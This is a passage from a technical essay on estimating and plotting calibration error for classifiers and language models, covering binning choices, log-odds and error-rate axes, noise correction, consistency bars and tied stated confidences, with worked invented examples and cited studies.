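Roelofs and colleagues also describe a variant that compares the bin's accuracy with each answer's confidence instead of the bin's mean confidence. It is never smaller than the ordinary ECE, but it isn't a reliable fix for cancellation because it can report an error for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, if such a model gives a hundred answers at 0.91 confidence and a hundred at 0.99, their pooled accuracy is 0.95. Each answer's confidence is 4 percentage points away from that, so the variant reports an error of 0.04.

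### When equal-frequency bins hide the problem

When a model rarely gives high confidence, as it might on very hard questions, equal-frequency bins can hide overconfidence that equal-width bins would reveal.

Take another 1,000 invented answers, in ten bins of a hundred. The top hundred consist of 80 answers between 0.7 and 0.8, with mean confidence 0.75, and 20 above 0.9, with mean confidence 0.95. Of the 80, 64 are right (80%). Of the 20, only 14 are right (70%). The equal-frequency diagram combines them:

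- mean confidence: (80 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.95)/100 = 0.79
- accuracy: (64 + 14)/100 = 0.78

The point lies one percentage point below the diagonal. With equal-width bins, the 20 answers have their own bin, which lies 25 points below the diagonal. Someone who acts only on answers above 0.9 would expect one error in those 20 and get six. An estimate from 20 answers is noisy, but it seems better here than a precise average over answers that mostly have a different confidence.

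Equal-frequency bins generally show more detail where confidence scores are crowded than where they are sparse. *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets* (2021) describes this loss of detail in the middle of the range, where models that label words give few scores. In medical risk models, few patients may have a high predicted risk, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that people with very different estimated probabilities can end up in the same group.

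Xenopoulos and colleagues plot reliability diagrams for the same model with both kinds of bins. The model looks well calibrated with equal-frequency bins but is visibly off between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. This is probably because few predictions fall in that range, so equal-frequency bins average them over wide intervals. Some of the deviation in the equal-width diagram may also be noise.

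*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* says that equal-frequency binning guarantees "a statistically meaningful number of samples" in every bin. The bin in the invented example does have enough answers, but 80 of its 100 come from outside the tail, in a range where the model behaves differently.

Overconfidence can remain visible even when a wide bin blurs it. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts in Nel's table include 20 above 0.9, with a mean of 0.946, and 14 of those events happened, almost the same figures as in the invented tail. With five equal-frequency bins of 60, the top bin would combine these forecasts with the 40 between 0.7 and 0.9, giving a mean confidence of 0.84 and a frequency of 0.63. The 21-point gap would still show overconfidence because the neighbouring forecasts were also too high, but a reader could no longer tell how the forecasts above 0.9 had done.

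Some researchers combine fixed bins with equal-frequency bins. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) first sorts forecasts into 101 narrow, fixed bins, then merges neighbours into a few bins with roughly equal counts, each above a minimum. This keeps the points on the diagram stable, but it can still merge a small group of forecasts near 100% with a larger group below it. If a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.99 matters, it seems safer to put a bin edge there and use equal-frequency bins on either side.

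### Why errors near 1 look small on a linear axis

Even with well-chosen bins, an ordinary reliability diagram compresses the region near 1. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 are less than a millimetre apart on a 10-centimetre axis, although the first implies one error in a hundred and the second one in a thousand.

| Confidence | Claimed errors | Position on a 10 cm axis | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
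| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 5.00 cm | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 9.00 cm | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 9.90 cm | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 cm | 6.9 |

Where many answers have similar confidence, equal-frequency bins produce points that nearly coincide. In the 1,000-answer example, the points for the top three bins are at the same height and within 0.4 millimetres of each other, so they look like one point.

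The vertical distances are misleading too. If a bin has a mean confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 99%, its point is 0.9 millimetres below the diagonal on a plot 10 centimetres high, although the model makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies. A bin with a mean confidence of 0.600 and an accuracy of 59.1% is equally far below the diagonal, but its error rate is 40.9% instead of 40%, which hardly matters. Both bins contribute equally to the ECE, because it uses the same vertical distances and equal-frequency bins have equal weight.

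### Log-odds axes

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at p = 0.5, and near 1 it rises by about 2.3 for each tenfold fall in the error rate. Plotting both axes in log-odds keeps perfect calibration on the diagonal but spreads out the points near 1. If a bin has a mean confidence of 0.995 (odds of 199 to 1) and an accuracy of 0.92 (odds of 11.5 to 1), the log-odds are 5.3 and 2.4, so its point lies 2.9 units below the diagonal.

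A simple and widely used model of miscalibration becomes a straight line on these axes. In *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, the logistic calibration framework relates the true probability q to the predicted probability p by

logit(q) = α + ζ · logit(p).

If ζ is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With α = 0 and ζ = 0.5, answers given with 0.99 confidence are right 90.9% of the time, and those given with 0.999 confidence are right 96.9% of the time. On linear axes, the gap shrinks from 8.1 points to 3.0, so the curve seems to return to the diagonal as confidence approaches 1. But the actual error rate is 9 times the claimed one at 0.99 and 31 times at 0.999. On log-odds axes, the line moves steadily away from the diagonal, which shows this growing ratio much more clearly.

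Researchers should average the confidences in a bin before converting the average to log-odds. Suppose a calibrated model gives half of a bin's answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.999. Its mean confidence and expected accuracy are both 0.9495, so the point belongs on the diagonal. Averaging the log-odds instead would place the point at a confidence of about 0.99 and make the model look overconfident.

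A log-odds axis also cannot show 0 or 1, which is a problem at high confidence because a bin of a hundred answers at 0.999 will usually contain no errors. The forum discussion *histograms are to cdfs as calibration plots are to* includes a calibration plot whose maker considered a log-odds vertical axis but didn't want to work out how to handle such bins. Adding half an error to every bin before plotting makes them plottable, but an error-free bin of a hundred then shows an error rate of about 0.5%, five times the 0.1% implied by 0.999 confidence. Drawing the point at the edge of the plot with an arrow avoids this false appearance of overconfidence.

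Confidences of exactly 1 cause the same trouble on the horizontal axis. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* notes that some recalibration methods output exactly 0 or 1. Rounding can also produce these values. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited a commercial decision model whose interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. Conventional rounding would turn both 0.996 and 0.9999 into 1.00, and no choice of axis could then separate them.

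### Error-rate axes

For readers who don't think in log-odds, the same information is clearer in a plot of the observed error rate against the claimed error rate, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The claimed error rate is 1 minus the mean confidence, and the observed rate is 1 minus the accuracy. Points where the two rates are equal still lie on the diagonal, but overconfident points now lie above it. All points on a line parallel to the diagonal have the same ratio of observed to claimed errors. In the 1,000-answer example, readers can see directly from the plot that the top 300 answers (0.5% errors claimed, 8% observed) have 16 times the claimed error rate.

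Geneticists have published plots of this type for years. A DNA sequencing machine attaches a quality score to each letter it reads, on the Phred scale:

Q = −10 log₁₀(probability of error).

A Phred score of 20 means a predicted error rate of one in a hundred, and 30 means one in a thousand. *ReQON*, a software package that corrects these scores, computes the observed error rate of all the letters with a given score and converts it to the Phred scale. It then plots observed against reported quality, with a 45-degree line showing where accurate scores would fall. On that plot, the top 300 invented answers would have a reported quality of 23 and an observed quality of 11.

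The package also summarizes the plot in one number, the average squared vertical distance of the points from the line, weighted by the share of letters with each score. The formula is the same as for the square of the RMS calibration error, except that it uses distances on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold excess of errors counts equally at 99% and at 99.9%.

*Sub-consensus haploid variant calling in long-read sequencing technology* used "quality-versus-quality" plots to check a sequencer's scores. It drew twelve random samples of a million letters each from sequenced copies of known DNA and compared the claimed scores with the errors found against the reference sequence. Samples this large make it possible to check very small error rates. Few language-model test sets are nearly as large, so the far end of a logarithmic plot will often be based on only a few errors.

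Weather researchers Bröcker and Smith also changed the scale in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (2007). They redraw the diagram on probability paper, which is graph paper with a stretched scale, to make quantitative comparisons easier. Their version works with any binning method.

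## Which bins estimate calibration better, and how many answers are needed

The invented examples so far treated each bin's accuracy as exact. With real test data, the accuracy of a bin of a hundred answers could have been a few points higher or lower if the researcher had picked different questions. Choosing how many bins to use is therefore a trade-off. A few wide bins average away real variation in accuracy, but with many narrow bins, each holds so few answers that the differences between them are mostly noise.

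### Why the binned error can be too low or too high

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* gives the proof mentioned earlier that binning can only understate the calibration error when data are unlimited. It also shows that, for any set of bins, there is a possible data set on which the binned error is 0 but the true RMS error is at least 0.49, because the model's confidence is far too high for half of each bin and far too low for the other half. Real models are unlikely to be that bad, but in the paper's ImageNet test, the RMS error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, and finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

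With limited data, noise pushes the score the other way. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so a bin that is 2 points too high by chance and a bin that is 2 points too low both increase it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, all with confidence very close to 0.95. Its true calibration error is 0, but its average ECE over many such test sets would be:

| Equal-frequency bins | Answers per bin | Average ECE |
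|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.036 |

The noise in the RMS error has a simple formula. In a calibrated bin with nₖ answers and confidence p, the expected squared gap is p(1 − p)/nₖ. Weighting each bin by nₖ/N and adding up all B bins gives

B · p(1 − p)/N.

So the noise in the squared error is proportional to the number of bins. In the example, the noise with ten bins is 0.000475, which corresponds to an RMS error of about 0.022.

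This is a problem for benchmarks that fix the number of answers per bin. If every bin holds 100 answers, the ratio of bins to answers, B/N, is always 1/100, and a calibrated model with confidence near 0.95 has an RMS error of about 0.022 however large the test is. With 40 answers per bin, the error is 0.034. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) likewise shows in theory that the bias from noise becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

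The two biases can also offset each other, so the average ECE on a test set is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024, *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*).

### Subtracting the noise

If noise adds a predictable amount to the squared error, a researcher can estimate that amount and subtract it. Meteorologists proposed such a "debiased" estimator in 2012. In the notation used above, it is

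Σ (nₖ/N) · [ (fₖ − oₖ)² − oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1) ].

The second term in the brackets estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, to estimate a binned model's squared error to within half of its true value, the plain formula needs a number of answers roughly proportional to B, while the debiased one needs a number roughly proportional to √B. With the debiased formula, quadrupling the number of bins therefore roughly doubles the answers needed. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, the debiased estimates were also closer than the plain ones to the value measured on all 7,000 evaluation images, especially with small samples or many bins.

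The correction removes noise but can't recover calibration errors that cancelled inside a bin. It also works poorly near 1, where a bin can have no wrong answers. In that case oₖ(1 − oₖ) is 0 and the formula subtracts nothing, even though a hundred right answers don't show that the accuracy is exactly 100%.

### Simulations in which the true error is known

On real data nobody knows the true calibration error, so it is hard to say which bins estimate it best. Roelofs and colleagues got around this by simulating models whose true error they could calculate:

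1. They took ten published sets of outputs from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.
2. For each set, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidence and another to the accuracy at each confidence.
3. They calculated the true calibration error from the two curves.
4. They drew 1,000 artificial test sets of a given size from the curves and computed the binned error on each.
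5. They took the average binned error minus the true error as the bias.

They squared the gaps, so their scores correspond to the RMS calibration error, although they call them ECE.

Equal-frequency bins had a smaller bias than equal-width bins on all three data sets and for all three binned estimators tested. The advantage was largest for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where confidence was most crowded near 1. The fitted curve for one CIFAR-10 model has a mean confidence of 98%, compared with 85% for an ImageNet model. With equal-width bins, most of the CIFAR answers fall in the top bin, which leaves too few in the lower bins for good estimates. The result probably also applies to language models with most of their answers above 0.9, because their confidence has a similar distribution, but the simulations did not include any language models.

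Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule, the monotonic sweep, for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-frequency bins and adds one at a time as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. When accuracy first falls, it goes back to the previous number of bins. The idea is that a reasonable model's accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises, so a fall is probably noise.

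The sweep had an average absolute bias of 0.347 across data sets, models and sample sizes, against 0.504 for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-frequency bins (both apparently in percentage points). For perfectly calibrated models, however, the debiased estimator was better. In one simulation of such a model, the best number of bins was four or fewer, and the sweep used too many. Both methods beat the usual 15 equal-width bins. Selecting among three recalibration methods by the usual score gave the best one for only three of the ten models, while selecting by the sweep did so for seven.

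The sweep treats any fall in accuracy as noise, which is a weakness at high confidence. In the 1,000-answer example, accuracy really does fall as confidence rises from 0.92 to 0.997. With two bins, accuracy rises from 0.914 to 0.936, but with three it falls in the last bin, so the rule stops at two. The resulting ECE is 0.0375, the same as with ten bins, because the split happens to separate the underconfident answers from the overconfident ones. But the diagram has only two points, and the higher-confidence one has a gap of 5.1 percentage points, so the diagram doesn't show that answers at 99.5% confidence are wrong 8% of the time.

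*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration scores. Roelofs and colleagues justify the rule for models trained to maximize the likelihood of the correct class. That justification may not cover verbalized confidence, which the model generates as text. For a diagram, it seems better to keep more bins and show how uncertain each one is.

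### Whether rankings stay the same

Nixon and colleagues tested whether the ranking of recalibration methods stays the same when the number of bins changes. They recalibrated one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods, then ranked the methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59 for calibration measures with equal-frequency bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. They therefore recommend equal-frequency bins.

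That is weaker evidence than the simulations. It comes from one model, and a stable ranking can be consistently wrong. Another table in the same paper even points the other way. It reports how well different calibration measures agree with each other about ten models, and here the measures with equal-width bins agreed more on all three data sets:

| Data set | Equal-width bins | Equal-frequency bins |
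|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | 0.16 | 0.12 |

This is consistent because agreement between measures and robustness to the number of bins are different properties, but the paper bases its recommendation on only one of them.

Its most striking result is that the choice of bins can change which recalibration method ranks best. Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities, ranked first of eight methods on the ordinary equal-width ECE, but fifth when the researchers changed only the bins to equal-frequency ones.

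### Evidence from small samples

Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, found that equal-frequency bins on their own gave larger errors than equal-width bins when estimating ECE for the confidence of the top-ranked class. They trained simple classifiers on artificial data and computed a near-exact ECE for each from about two million further cases. They then estimated the ECE from test sets of 30 to 500 cases and recorded the error that 95% of the estimates stayed below. Above 300 cases, many of the estimators performed about equally well.

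Posocco and Bonnefoy suggest that letting the bins adapt to the data makes the estimate more variable. Roelofs and colleagues, however, found that the variance depended little on the type of bin. The two teams probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Roelofs and colleagues averaged over test sets, which shows bias, while Posocco and Bonnefoy looked at the bad cases, where variance matters too. Posocco and Bonnefoy also used simple classifiers, whose confidence values may have been less crowded, and that would reduce the advantage of equal-frequency bins. The simulations of Roelofs and colleagues seem closer to the case of a language model with thousands of answers at confidence near 1. Neither kind of bin gives a trustworthy score on a test with a hundred answers.

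### How many bins

Futami and Fujisawa derive the best rate at which to add bins. For equal-width bins, they prove that the average distance between the ECE and the true error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B · ln 2/N),

where L limits how steeply the true accuracy can change with confidence. The first term is the cost of averaging inside bins and shrinks as B grows. The second is the cost of noise and grows with B. The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of N, so doubling the number of bins takes eight times as many answers. The same rate holds for equal-frequency bins.

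The theory shows how fast the best number of bins grows with the number of answers, but doesn't give an exact number. With L = 1 and 1,000 answers, the formula is smallest at about 23 bins, although the cube root of 1,000 is 10. Even with 23 bins, it only guarantees that the estimated ECE is within 0.27 of the true value on average, which is far too loose to be useful for gaps of a few points. The corresponding formula for equal-frequency bins gives larger values, but that doesn't show that these bins do worse, because an upper limit can be far above the actual error. The proof also assumes that confidence varies continuously, so it doesn't cover models that state only a few round numbers.

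Language-model researchers have mostly borrowed rules like this one instead of testing them against a known true error. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) follows the cube-root rule, using 14 bins for 3,000 answers, and notes that the ECE can differ significantly between 10 and 14 bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* uses Sturges' rule, the logarithmic rule described earlier. It reports the same qualitative conclusions with a square-root rule or a fixed number of bins when there are at least 500 questions. Posocco and Bonnefoy found that the square-root rule adds bins slightly too fast.

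| Answers | Cube root | Sturges' rule | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 15 | 100 |

For about 1,000 answers, two of these rules make about 10 equal-frequency bins a reasonable default. If the conclusion changes with 5 or 20 bins, the data probably can't support it.

### How many answers a calibration score needs

Roelofs and colleagues also estimated how many answers a test needs to detect miscalibration. Allowing a 5% chance of wrongly calling a perfectly calibrated model miscalibrated, they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a true error of 2%. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. The sweep did better than 15 equal-width bins but was still subject to these limits.

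Those simulations spread confidence evenly from 0 to 1. Near 1, measured accuracy varies less by chance, so it takes fewer answers to detect a gap of the same size. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 0.99 confidence, but its true accuracy on them is 97%. We would expect about 15 wrong answers, compared with 5 if the model were calibrated. A calibrated model would give ten or more wrong answers about 3% of the time, while this model would do so about 93% of the time. So 500 answers at this confidence are enough to detect a 2-point gap.

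Many tests of language models use fewer answers than that. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) had only 40 to 50 valid answers in each setting. One setting had an ECE of 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.049 between repeated runs, and the paper rightly describes this as indistinguishable from the 0.044 in another setting. It also describes 40 to 50 answers as the minimum for a stable ECE, which seems optimistic because a perfectly calibrated model that gave 45 answers at 0.9 confidence would have an average ECE of 0.036 even with a single bin.

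*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects a language model's expected calibration error (ECE). It drew 100 random subsets of each size from 771 test items about gender bias and computed the ECE on each. The average fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, as expected if noise inflates the score in small samples. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 understates the variation because subsets of 500 from the same 771 items overlap heavily. Independent samples of 500 would probably have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

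Someone comparing two models can use the same approach to plan a test. *Calibration without Ground Truth* draws 1,000 subsets of each size, compares the two models' ECEs on each subset, and looks for the smallest size at which the same model has the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of the subsets. This requires already having a large marked test set, and any bias in the ECE also affects the result.

### The error bar of a single bin

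For a claim about answers at 99% confidence, the uncertainty of the top bin matters more than that of the whole score. The textbook 95% interval for the bin's accuracy is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed accuracy and n is the number of answers in the bin.

That interval is unreliable when accuracy is near 1. If 98 of 100 answers are right, it runs from 0.953 to 1.007, although accuracy can't exceed 1. If all 100 are right, the estimated standard error is 0, so the interval has no width. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates a model's accuracy on each question from repeated answers, warns that such intervals can contain the true value less often than they should when accuracy is close to 0 or 1 or the sample is small.

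The Wilson interval avoids both problems. Instead of using the observed accuracy ô to estimate the noise, it includes every true accuracy p for which ô would lie within z standard errors of p. Solving for p gives

[ ô + z²/(2n) ± z · √( ô(1 − ô)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result always stays between 0 and 1.

In Nel's table, Claude Opus 4.5 made 20 forecasts above 0.9, with a mean of 0.946, and 14 were right. The Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 0.48 to 0.85, so even this small bin is good evidence of overconfidence, but the gap between confidence and accuracy could be anywhere from about 9 to 47 points. In the 1,000-answer example, a bin with 92 of 100 right has an interval from 0.85 to 0.96. Pooling the top three bins, with 276 of 300 right, narrows the interval to 0.88 to 0.95.

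### Bins without errors

A top bin with no errors is strong evidence of near-perfect accuracy only if it contains many answers. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − e)ⁿ, or approximately exp(−en). This falls to 5% when en is about 3, which gives the "rule of three": after n answers without an error, we can rule out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence.

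Getting 100 out of 100 answers right is still compatible with an error rate of 3%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 answers without a mistake, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. An error-free bin of 100 answers at 0.999 confidence sits almost exactly on the diagonal, but the model's true error rate could still be 3%, thirty times the 0.1% its confidence implies.

It is much easier to show that a very high confidence is wrong. A calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 0.999 confidence would make two or more errors in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests, so two errors are strong evidence of overconfidence if the answers were marked correctly. At 0.99, where we expect one error, it takes four to reach significance at the 5% level, because three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

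### Consistency bars

An error bar around a point shows which true accuracies fit the data. Bröcker and Smith turned the question round and asked where the point could fall if the model were perfectly calibrated. Their answer, the consistency bar, works with any kind of bin:

1. Draw N confidence values at random from the model's own N values, allowing repeats.
2. For each value p, mark an imaginary answer right with probability p. This makes the imaginary model perfectly calibrated.
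3. Put the imaginary answers into the diagram's bins and compute the share that are right in each.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.
5. For each bin, find the range that contains the middle 95% of these shares, and draw it as a vertical bar across the diagonal.

RDocumentation's *ReliabilityDiagram*, a help page for statistical software, gives defaults of 10 bins, 500 repetitions and 95% bars. Some researchers use wider bars, such as the 99% bars in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019). A point outside its bar is hard to explain by chance alone.

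An ordinary bootstrap redraws the answers together with their real marks. Consistency resampling instead generates new marks from an assumed relation between confidence and accuracy, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. This is an advantage near confidence 1, because bootstrapping an error-free bin can only produce more error-free bins. The bootstrap error bar then has no width, while the consistency bar still has a sensible one. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes that the assumed relation can be any known function, so the same steps can also show how much a diagram would vary for a model with a specific kind of miscalibration.

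Three bins from the 1,000-answer example show how the bars change how we read the diagram. For the ranges below, we treat all hundred answers in a bin as having the bin's mean confidence, so full resampling would give slightly different ranges.

| Mean confidence | Gap (points) | 95% consistency bar | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.920 | −5.0 | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.980 | +2.0 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.96 |
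| 0.995 | +7.5 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.92 |

The 5-point underconfidence at 0.92 and the 2-point overconfidence at 0.98 are both just within the range of chance. The gap at 0.995 is far outside its error bar. On the plain diagram, the gaps at 0.92 and 0.995 look similar in size, but only the one at 0.995 is convincing evidence of miscalibration on its own.

A point inside its bar doesn't prove calibration, as the error-free bin at 0.999 shows. In a diagram with ten 95% bars, a calibrated model could have at least one point outside its bar up to 40% of the time, so a single point slightly outside is weak evidence of miscalibration. Using 99.5% bars lowers that 40% to about 5%.

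Both kinds of bar also assume that the answers are independent. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that meteorologists' intervals for reliability diagrams rely on this assumption. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, show that without independence, even perfectly reliable forecasts deviate further from the diagonal than ordinary consistency bars allow. Wind speeds in neighbouring hours are similar, for example, so a thousand hourly forecasts contain much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Their version of the resampling preserves the correlation over time and gives more accurate bars.

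Tests of language models can have the same problem when several questions share a passage or when a researcher asks the model each question several times. For example, 300 error-free answers might come from 60 questions, each asked five times. If the model always gets a question right all five times or wrong all five times, the test contains only 60 independent results, and the rule of three excludes error rates above 5%, not 1%. Resampling whole questions instead of single answers makes the error bars account for this dependence.

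## When many answers carry the same confidence value

Cutting a sorted list into equal parts works well when confidence values differ. Token probabilities nearly always differ, but stated confidences often repeat, because a model that writes a whole number from 0 to 100 uses far fewer than the 101 possible values. If 400 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of exactly 0.95, dividing the list into ten bins of 100 splits those 400 arbitrarily across several bins.

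### How strongly stated confidence clusters

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured the clustering in six language models. The models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), 1,319 from GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and 817 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). After each answer, the model had to give its confidence as an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The figures below are averages over the three data sets.

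| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers with it | Share with the three commonest values | Accuracy at the commonest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% |

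No model used more than 28 different confidence values, and Qwen3-30B used only 15. Every model was overconfident at its most common value, by 10 to 29 points. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95, it was wrong three times as often as the 5% that value implies. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on about a fifth of the answers it gave a confidence of 100.

The most common confidence value, 100, also carried little information about whether an answer was right. On MMLU, Gemini was right on 83% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 100 and on 82% of all its answers, so it must have been right on about 80% of the answers it gave with lower confidence.

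Dai and Wang then changed the scale to see whether the clusters would move. On a scale from 3 to 38, about a fifth of the permitted integers are multiples of five, but 58% of GPT-5.2's values were. Qwen3-30B gave values well outside that range in 21% of its responses. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models' values stayed near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's values covered only 3% of the range. Even at a temperature of 1, which lets a model pick less likely tokens, 88% of GPT-5.2's values on the ordinary scale were multiples of five.

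Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU is 0.07 in one table and 0.082 in another, apparently for the same answers and the same ten equal-width bins. Dai and Wang also report that a randomly chosen right answer from Gemini had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. But their other results imply that well over half of Gemini's wrong answers had a confidence of 100, which no right answer can exceed. If ties count as half, the rate can't be above about 65% on any of the three data sets.

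The clustering is probably real, because it appeared in other tests too, but the exact size of any effect in Dai and Wang's tables deserves less trust. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, Apple's on-device model hardly varied its stated confidence. Scale AI, a data company, found that OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence on nearly every GSM8K question.

### Cutting through a tied group

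Suppose 200 answers all have confidence 0.95 and 190 of them are right, so they are perfectly calibrated. Bins of 100 answers split the group in two. If the ten wrong answers happen to come first in the sorted list, the first bin has an accuracy of 0.90 and the second has 1.00. The diagram then shows two points at the same horizontal position, one 0.05 below the diagonal and one 0.05 above it. The computed ECE of this group is 0.05, although the true value is 0.

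This order is easy to produce by accident. When Python sorts a list of (confidence, mark) pairs, it orders those with equal confidence by mark. Wrong answers have the mark 0, so they come before the right ones in every tied group. Sorting by confidence alone avoids this but can preserve some other pattern. If the file lists all the chemistry questions before all the history questions, a sort that leaves tied items in their original order will produce a chemistry bin and a history bin, both at 0.95.

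Dimitriadis and colleagues call equal-frequency bins only a "seemingly effective" improvement on equal-width ones, because the diagrams remain unstable. The instability typically arises when many forecasts share a value at the edge between two bins. It also affects scores computed from the same bins, including the reliability term of the Brier score and the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic. It can occur even in large data sets, and they found examples in weather, earth science, social science and economics.

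There are several ways to handle a tied group.

Shuffling the tied answers before sorting splits them between bins at random. This removes any pattern in their order, but each bin's accuracy is still noisy. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 0.9 every time still has an RMS error of about 0.03 with bins of 100 answers. Narrow bins are always noisier, but they show more detail only when the answers have different confidences. With ties, every bin estimates the same accuracy. For example, 900 answers at 0.9 could give one estimate with a typical error of 1 percentage point, but nine bins of 100 give nine estimates with typical errors of 3 points each.

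Shuffling also changes the diagram on each run unless the researcher fixes the random seed. Averaging over many shuffles solves that problem. The researcher can get the same result without shuffling by counting each tied answer as "0.9 right" if 90% of its group was right.

Tied answers can all be kept in the same bin. The bins then have unequal sizes, so the ECE has to weight them by their actual counts instead of by 1/B. The quantile option in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, does this by taking the bin edges from percentiles of the confidence values and then assigning each answer by its value. Where several percentiles are equal, the bins between them are empty and the function drops them. About two thirds of Gemini's MMLU answers had confidence 100, so every percentile from the 40th upwards would be 100, and a request for ten bins would return at most five.

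Other software splits ties between bins. PyHealth, a Python library for medical machine learning, fills its equal-sized bins by position in the sorted list, then sets each edge at the midpoint between the last answer of one bin and the first answer of the next. If both answers have confidence 0.95, the edge is also 0.95 and doesn't show which bin each answer at 0.95 went into.

If a model uses only 20 different confidence values, the diagram can have one point for each. Each bin then contains a single value, so there are no bin edges to choose, and the plot comes as close as the data allow to the definition of calibration. Any other rule that keeps ties together merges some of these points. Merging can't raise the ECE, so one point per value gives the highest ECE possible under such rules.

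This method works poorly for rare confidence values. If 920 of 1,000 answers share three values and the other 80 are spread over 14 more, each of those 14 has about six answers, too few to estimate its accuracy. It seems best to give every value with at least 50 or so answers its own point and to merge the rest with neighbouring values.

### The same answers under different rules

Another invented set of 1,000 answers, with only four stated values, shows how much the rule matters:

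| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 230 | 0.92 | −2 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | +5 |
| 1.00 | 250 | 215 | 0.86 | +14 |

This table is already a complete reliability diagram, with one point per row. Its message is simple: the model is fairly well calibrated up to 0.90 and increasingly overconfident above that. The scores under five rules are:

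| Rule | Occupied bins | ECE | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal-width bins, 0.90 in the top bin | 2 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Ten equal-width bins, 0.90 in the bin below | 2 or 3, see below | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| One point per value | 4 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| Ten equal-frequency bins, ties in random order | 10 | about 0.060 | about 0.079 |
| Ten equal-frequency bins, wrong answers first among ties | 10 | 0.100 | 0.155 |

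The second row has three occupied bins if 0.80 also goes into the bin below its edge and two if it doesn't, but the scores are the same to three decimals either way.

The order in the last row is the most misleading. It puts only right answers in the top two bins, so the diagram shows perfect calibration at 100% confidence, although the model gets 14% of those answers wrong. The errors appear instead in two lower bins, each with a gap of 32.5 points. If the right answers came first, the top bin would have an accuracy of 65%. The top point can therefore fall anywhere from 0.65 to 1.00, depending only on how the sort orders the 250 answers at 1.00.

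### Two scores for the same model

Dai and Wang also computed the ECE on MMLU with ten bins of each kind, for two models and two scales:

| Model | Scale | Equal-width ECE | Equal-frequency ECE | Difference |
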